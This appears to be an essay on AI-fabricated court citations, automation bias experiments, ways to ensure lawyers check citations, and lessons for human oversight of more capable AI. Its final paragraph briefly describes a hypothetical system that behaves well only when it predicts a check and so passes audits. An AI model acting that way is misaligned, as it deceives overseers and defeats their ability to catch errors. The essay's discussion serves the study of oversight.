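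Lawyers might do better than the participants in many such experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while the four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. But the Pakistani physicians, who were experts working on diagnosis, still did worse with flawed advice.

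### Warnings, flags and forced questions

General warnings seem to do little. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on people using AI for practical tasks and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not detectably change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited.

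*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much of an AI system's bias people picked up. But lawyers have been warned about fabricated citations since 2023, and Calvert notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known US law firms, still apologized to a bankruptcy judge in 2026 for a filing that contained them.

Warnings about a particular answer may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models.

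That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the traffic light, because the same physicians also saw the benchmark figure. Still, a citation checker that marks the doubtful citations in a brief is much more like the traffic light than a general warning is.

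Designers can also force people to think before they accept AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. A control group got no questions.

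People asked to consider assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those asked to consider changed steps, but the effect was small (Cramér's V = 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). No type of question significantly reduced acceptance of flawed drafts compared with the control group, which was asked no questions. After adjustment for personal traits and the task, people asked to consider assumptions gave less accurate feedback than the control group. The experiment therefore only weakly supports adding reflection questions to a filing form.

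*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, "become ceremonial" or make users more attached to a mistaken first view. The paper supports this with argument rather than experimental results, but a certificate that a lawyer signs on every filing could become routine in the same way.

Some measures make people more suspicious of AI advice without helping them pick out the errors. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026), delaying AI advice and showing it selectively made people rely on it less when it was wrong but also ignore it more often when it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the rejected advice was correct. Richer displays changed how often participants followed the advice but not how well they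 told good advice from bad.

Indiscriminate suspicion is less of a problem for citations than for face matching, and it is useful if it leads to a lookup. Someone who wrongly rejects a correct face match has made a mistake, but a lawyer who wrongly doubts a genuine case opens it and loses a few minutes.

### Sources that nobody opens

Showing people the sources behind an AI answer somewhat reduces their agreement with wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI gave only an answer, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. When it also explained its answer, agreement rose to 82.8% without links and 76.9% with them, so a persuasive explanation canceled most of the benefit of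 the links.

In one study, each participant saw four questions with sources, and 189 of the 308 didn't open any of the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in the answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random links. They checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%.

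These participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, so lawyers would probably check more often than they did. But the results suggest that attaching cases to a brief could make it look reliable to a judge who doesn't open them.

Reading the source doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources. The physicians had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer before they could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

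When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 if at least one source did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the apparent support at random, so some of these questions may have been harder. The pattern still matters for misrepresented sources, because a lawyer can open a real case, find a passage on the right topic and wrongly conclude that it supports the brief.

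### Does telling people they are responsible make them check?

The rules on signatures assume that people check more carefully when they know they are responsible. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with 96 physicians in China. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's advice on each, and could change their answers if they disagreed with it.

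Physicians told they were fully responsible got 59.6% of the diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a control group given no such statement. Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, though that drop could be due to chance (P = 0.07). A fourth group, whose reminder of responsibility was tied to disagreements with the AI, got 71.7% right, 12.5 points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

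The fourth group changed its answers more often than the control group, so it may have gained by accepting more good advice from the AI. Its gain therefore does not establish that a reminder at the right moment makes people check. Each group had only 24 physicians, and nobody faced a real penalty, so the experiment is a weak test of sanctions. It suggests, however, that a statement of responsibility by itself may change very little.

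A reminder that appears when a professional and the AI disagree is also hard to adapt to citations. A physician forms a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a lawyer who hasn't read a case has no view of it to compare with ChatGPT's. A citation checker could trigger the reminder instead by flagging the case.

The timing of accountability needs a separate test. People might work differently if they know in advance that they will have to explain how they checked than if they learn the consequences only after an error. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered forecasting experiment, varies whether people are accountable for the AI's errors. It is due to run until December 2027 and has no results yet.

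### Comparing the arrangements

It is unclear whether anyone has compared false citations before and after a certification rule or a publisher's ban. Many of the rules are too new for a long-term comparison, and those in California and the Tenth Circuit don't start until January 2027. Larger reviews of AI failures don't provide such a comparison. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses reported in 6,893 incident entries but did not assess whether the responses worked.

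The comparison below therefore relies mostly on how each arrangement operates and on experiments from other fields.

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | Proof of the check | Who pays | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and discipline | The signer, if the threat works | Before filing, or not at all | None | The signer; opponents and courts pay to find errors | The growing count can't settle it |
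| Disclosure of AI use | Nobody has to | No set time | None | The filer, very little | General warnings have weak effects |
| Certification | The signer | Before filing, if the statement is honest | A signed statement | The filer | Unclear |
| Named checker who records supporting passages | One person on the team | Before filing | A record that an auditor can test | The filer or client | Unclear, but it addresses the failures in *Lexos* and *Johnson* |
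| Copies of cited cases | Whoever collects them | Before filing or signing | The copies, which don't prove that anyone read them | The filer or court | People in experiments rarely opened sources |
| Software screening | The court or publisher, then the filer | On arrival | A list of flags and responses | Mostly the court or publisher | Finds nonexistent cases well in tests; specific flags helped physicians |
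| Checking by the opponent | The other side's lawyer | After filing | A letter or brief | The other side's client | Finds some errors and misses an unknown number |
| Publisher's ban | The authors, if the threat works | Before submission, or not at all | None | The authors; moderators and readers find errors | Unclear |

Fines, bans and disclosure don't require anyone to show that a check took place. Fines and bans assign blame after someone finds an error, and they influence behavior before then only if people expect to be caught. They are still necessary because any other arrangement needs a penalty for people who cheat. Bans can also remove repeat offenders such as Arleesha Wilson.

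Certification is a little better because the signer has to make a promise when filing, but people can sign without checking the citations. In April 2026, California's State Bar accused the lawyer Omid Khalifeh of citing a nonexistent case and falsely certifying that he had verified it, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026). If the charge is right, the certificate gave the bar another false statement to punish but didn't prevent the error.

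Honest people can also overestimate how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites what appears to be the survey that Tay described, in which about 42% of researchers said they pasted in reference entries without checking them and 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations. At least 29% therefore gave both answers. Some may have thought of pasted entries as separate from AI citations, but a signed promise is still weak evidence that someone opened the source.

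Three arrangements can stop a document before a judge relies on it: a record of supporting passages, copies of the cited cases, and screening on arrival. They work even when people see no reason to check.

Screening is the way to find fabricated cases that takes the least work. Suppose a court receives 1,000 unchecked briefs with 20 citations each, and 220 of the briefs contain a false one. Looking up every citation at a minute each would take about 333 hours and find most of the 220. Without screening, if each of those briefs had a 5% chance of being caught, 11 would be. Real filings would contain fewer errors because many lawyers check their citations, so each error would take longer to find, but software can do much of the work.

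Screening software should look up sources in a database instead of asking a chatbot whether they are valid. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models that could search online classified 100 references as valid or invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing.

Reducing misrepresentation of sources requires the record of passages, which would cost careful lawyers little. Someone who has just read a case can copy the relevant passage in perhaps a minute, which adds $133 to a brief with 20 citations. A lawyer who hasn't read the cases would also have to spend about $1,333 on reading them, but lawyers already have a duty to do that.

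People could still copy a passage that only seems relevant, just as the physicians in Chanda's study accepted sources that seemed to support a wrong answer. For the few cases on which the argument depends, a second person should compare the passage with the sentence in the brief, preferably before reading the drafter's explanation. The explanation could sway them, since explanations in Kim's experiment made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

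### A study that could settle the question

A court could test these arrangements through its electronic filing system. It could randomly assign lawyers to one of four groups for a year:

- The current rule, with no new step.
- A certificate that someone has checked every citation.
- A form that requires the supporting passage for each citation.
- An automatic lookup that lists unmatched cases and lets the filer correct or confirm them before submission.

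The court should randomize by lawyer rather than by filing, because a lawyer who has to enter passages for one brief may start checking all of them. Lawyers who work together should be in the same group because this habit may spread between them.

The researchers would then audit a random sample of filings from every group, whether or not anyone had complained about them, which would avoid the main problem with Charlotin's count. The auditors shouldn't know which group a filing came from. They should report fabricated citations and misrepresented sources separately, since an automatic lookup might reduce only the fabricated ones.

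Such a study is feasible. If 5% of filings under the current rule contain a false citation, the researchers would need about 900 filings per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. They would need more if each lawyer contributed several filings. Looking up every citation in 3,600 filings with 20 citations each would take 1,200 hours, at a minute per citation. Reading three randomly chosen sources per filing would take another 1,800 hours.

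The court could also test whether the chance of being caught deters lawyers more than the size of the penalty. It could tell some lawyers that it will audit 5% of their filings and others that it will audit half, and keep the penalties the same. If the lawyers who face more audits file far fewer false citations, courts should spend more on detection before they raise fines again.

The researchers should also record how many self-represented litigants abandon their cases, because a form that halves false citations but makes many of them give up would do more harm than good. They should measure how long filers spend on each step and how many genuine citations filers remove because the software couldn't find them.

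A cheaper study could measure the effects of rules that are about to change. Filings stay on the docket, so researchers can audit random samples from the Tenth Circuit before and after January 2027 and do the same for appeals courts without a new rule. If the share of briefs with a false citation fell from 5% to 3% in the Tenth Circuit and from 5% to 4% elsewhere, the best estimate of the rule's effect would be a reduction of one percentage point. The study would be less convincing than a randomized trial because courts that adopt such rules may differ in other ways, but it wouldn't require any court's permission.

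## What the cases suggest for human oversight of more capable AI

Many plans for safe AI depend on a person catching the system's mistakes. Citations are a useful test of these plans because the conditions are unusually favorable. The argument from citations to other work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A citation is easy to check, because a public record usually shows whether the source exists.
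2. Trained people with a clear duty and real penalties still often fail to check citations.
3. Much of what more capable AI produces will be harder to check.
4. So naming a responsible person won't by itself produce oversight of that work.

The conclusion is modest, since people might still oversee such work well if they had enough time, good tools and a defined task. Even so, the first two premises need some qualification, and better AI could make the conclusion matter less.

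### How easy are citations to check?

Checking that a source exists is one of the easiest forms of oversight, because a lookup takes around a minute and two people who do it properly will get the same answer.

Checking what a source says is harder. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a literature review that Claude wrote from papers it had rated most relevant. The review seemed competent at first. Only someone who knew the field could spot its faults, and fixing them meant reading the papers.

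The first premise is therefore true of fabricated citations but only partly true of misrepresented sources. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because people often missed errors that were easy to catch. More than half of the court matters Demir counted involved no misrepresented source, and a lookup or word search would probably have caught most of the errors in those matters.

### How often do people fail to check?

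The second premise is weaker than it looks because successful checks leave no record. If a lawyer looks up ChatGPT's cases, finds that one is fake and deletes it, Charlotin's database will never include the brief.

Suppose people file a million documents with AI-drafted citations and check 95% of them. If 22% of the 50,000 unchecked documents contain a false citation and courts catch a fifth of those, the database gains 2,200 cases. It would gain the same number if people filed only 100,000 such documents and checked half. The actual total of 2,334 is consistent with either rate of checking.

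Audits of research papers largely avoid this problem because they cover papers that nobody has complained about. At the 2025 ACL conferences, 2.6% of papers had a confirmed fabricated reference. If one in four unchecked AI-drafted reference lists contained a fabricated reference, about 10% of the papers would have had an unchecked AI-drafted list. The one in four is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, most authors either checked their references or didn't get them from AI.

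So "often" in the second premise should probably be "sometimes". The conclusion still holds, but how much it matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. A court can strike a bad brief, but a 5% failure rate would be much more worrying for someone approving changes to a hospital's dosing software.

### Code review under a doubled load

One objection to the argument is that people skip citation checks because citations seem routine, and would take more care over harder or more important work. Code review at software companies, where programmers normally check each other's code before it goes into a product, offers some evidence. Reviewers can't just look up the right answer. They have to understand what a change should do and how it affects the rest of the program, and a defect may not appear for months.

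*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company roughly met that goal in April 2026, and by then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

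| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew so much, the number of pull requests with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Reviewers' workload is a likelier problem than greater trust in AI-written code, since each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests than on similar ones by the same developer in the same month, so they don't seem to have trusted code more because AI wrote it. A reviewer who approved a pull request without commenting may also have read the code.

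It is unclear whether the software got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures don't capture undetected defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what human reviewers would have caught.

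The study therefore supports only part of the argument. Each change got less human checking even though the company still had human reviewers. The study covered only one company, which had unusually large AI budgets, and the reduced checking may not have done much harm there.

### The moral crumple zone

If one of those reviewers approves a serious defect, it may be unfair to blame them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

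One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated systems. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

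Elish writes about public blame more than legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

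The concept fits most of the lawyers badly. Although Seth in *Lexos* and Howe in *Farris* had little control over what the AI system wrote, they had complete control over what they filed, and both could have opened the cited cases and deleted anything they couldn't confirm.

The concept fits Doell, the Lexos associate, somewhat better, because his superiors had told him not to review the substance of Seth's work. It also draws attention to the toolmakers, since Howe lost his fee and his client while the court did not penalize his supplier. But Howe was at fault, so the problem in his case is at most that he bore all of the blame.

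A fair test of responsibility is whether the person could have caught the error with the information, time and authority they had. A lawyer with a Westlaw account and a free week usually could have caught it. A code reviewer with double the usual load might not have. Someone supervising an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour almost certainly wouldn't have, and punishing that person would do little to prevent the next error.

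### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include tools that help courts research and interpret the law, but generally not tools that lawyers use to write briefs. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and reject the output or stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

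Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, and requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. This is better than ignoring the problem, but the citation cases give little reason to think awareness is enough. Lawyers have had warnings about ChatGPT since 2023, and general warnings had weak effects in experiments.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that awareness is also hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual contains a warning, but not whether the overseer keeps it in mind while working. The paper also argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Context mattered for the code reviewers, for example, because knowing about automation bias wouldn't have given them more time.

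Under more practical parts of the Act, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate checks prevent each person from relying on the other, as most of the Lexos signers did.

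None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. The extra time could still be useful if the standards bodies spend it working out how to measure oversight. A standard could require organizations to plant known errors in a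 system's output and record how many the overseers catch.

### Three experts check an AI's ideas

Human oversight can also work well on very difficult material. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight (such as length) that connects every point in a network. An algorithm runs in linear time if its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a method that came extremely close to linear time and another that achieved it using random choices, but finding a linear-time method without randomness had been an open problem for decades.

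The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They verified the ideas carefully, then simplified and clarified them.

This is harder than looking up a citation, and they did it without a court threatening to fine them. One likely reason is that checking was their main contribution, whereas in *Lexos* it was a leftover task that each lawyer could assume someone else had done. The three also had the right expertise, and a mathematical proof should contain everything an expert needs to check it. An AI system's business advice or medical prediction often leaves out some of the information needed to check it.

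The example has its own selection problem, since we don't hear about researchers who checked an AI's ideas badly and posted nothing. It also took three specialists to produce one paper. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the next day, Aaronson said that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. At three specialists per result, checking them all would take more than 1,100 specialist assignments.

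### Proofs that a computer can check

For some of those results, a computer had already checked the proof. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand. The practice is becoming common. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another algorithms paper written with help from Astra, came with Lean files that anyone can run.

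This is the best reply to the third premise, because a result can be very hard to find and still easy to check. People have much less left to do, but they still have to confirm that the Lean version states the theorem they care about. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that someone could mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the software verifies the wrong theorem. He thinks Lean has a good track record and expects people to get better at this translation.

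The remaining task resembles checking whether a citation misrepresents its source, but reading a theorem's statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

Lean doesn't check everything in a paper. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed their main ideas with Astra and stated that they had verified all the content, "including references". That assurance is useful, but readers can't check it by computer as they can a Lean proof.

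The bigger limit is that most work has no precise statement to prove. A programmer might prove that code meets a written specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what users need. Nobody can yet define in Lean what it means for a legal strategy to serve a client well.

### Could better AI make human checking less important?

In some fields, an AI system may already be more reliable than the person checking it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

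The researchers at first thought Astra had made several other mistakes. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each case. An overseer who had trusted the experts' original solutions would have replaced correct results with wrong ones.

The experts were still useful, because they looked again when Astra's answers differed from theirs and found their own errors. But this method finds errors only where the expert's and the model's answers differ. If both had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again.

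The result also comes from problems chosen because their answers can be checked. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists must also pick good questions and turn them into calculations, and that current agents still need experts to guide them. Claude Opus 5.5 got one problem wrong because it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data specified in the question. A checker who only confirmed that the paper existed and was on topic would have missed the error.

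When AI makes fewer errors, fewer can get past reviewers even if they catch a smaller share. Suppose 5% of 1,000 pieces of AI work contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Ten get through. If a better model makes errors in only 0.5% of the work, and reviewers become so complacent that they catch just 20%, four get through.

But people also use better AI for more work. If the amount of work rose 3.1-fold, as it did at the software company, about 12 errors would get through, slightly more than before. The errors might also be more serious if people trusted the system with more important decisions. So the case for relaxing oversight depends on the error rate falling faster than use and stakes grow, and whether it does could easily vary by field.

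Models could also check each other. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI to end up reviewing the papers AI writes, because people can't read fast enough to keep up. Some evidence is encouraging. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature family journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers didn't, 81.8% were correct.

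However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. This overlap is a reason to worry that AI reviewers also miss the same errors, though it doesn't prove that they do. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 10% do. A person, or a program that works differently, may therefore catch more of the errors a model misses than another similar model would.

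### Which lessons carry over

The most general lesson is that oversight needs someone with time to do it. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The same planning would help a hospital or a government office. If each check takes ten minutes, one person can do at most 48 in an eight-hour day. An office whose AI system makes 400 decisions a day would need nine people to check them all. If it can afford only one, it should choose which decisions that person will check and stop describing the rest as overseen.

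Organizations should also test their overseers before something goes wrong. Known failures are a poor guide to how often people check, as Charlotin's database illustrates. If an organization plants 50 errors and the overseers catch 15, it has learned, without anyone being harmed, that they are a weak safeguard. The planted errors need to look like real ones, or people may learn to spot only the fakes.

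Penalties don't carry over so easily to oversight of more capable AI. A fine can work on lawyers because they can avoid it by looking up the cases they cite. A reviewer who can't find the error even with effort can avoid a fine only by refusing the job or rejecting everything the system produces.

Courts also have ways to find and fix errors that other settings lack. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look for fake cases, the filings usually stay public, and a judge can strike a brief or withdraw an order. Code inside a private company has no opposing party looking for mistakes, so its errors may take longer to surface. An AI agent might also delete records or send money that nobody can recover, and checking its work afterwards would then be too late.

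The largest difference from overseeing more capable AI is that fabricated citations are accidents. A language model doesn't invent a case because it predicts that nobody will look it up. A more capable system that behaved well only when it predicted a check could pass the same audits that catch careless errors. The citation cases provide almost no evidence about how to oversee such a system.
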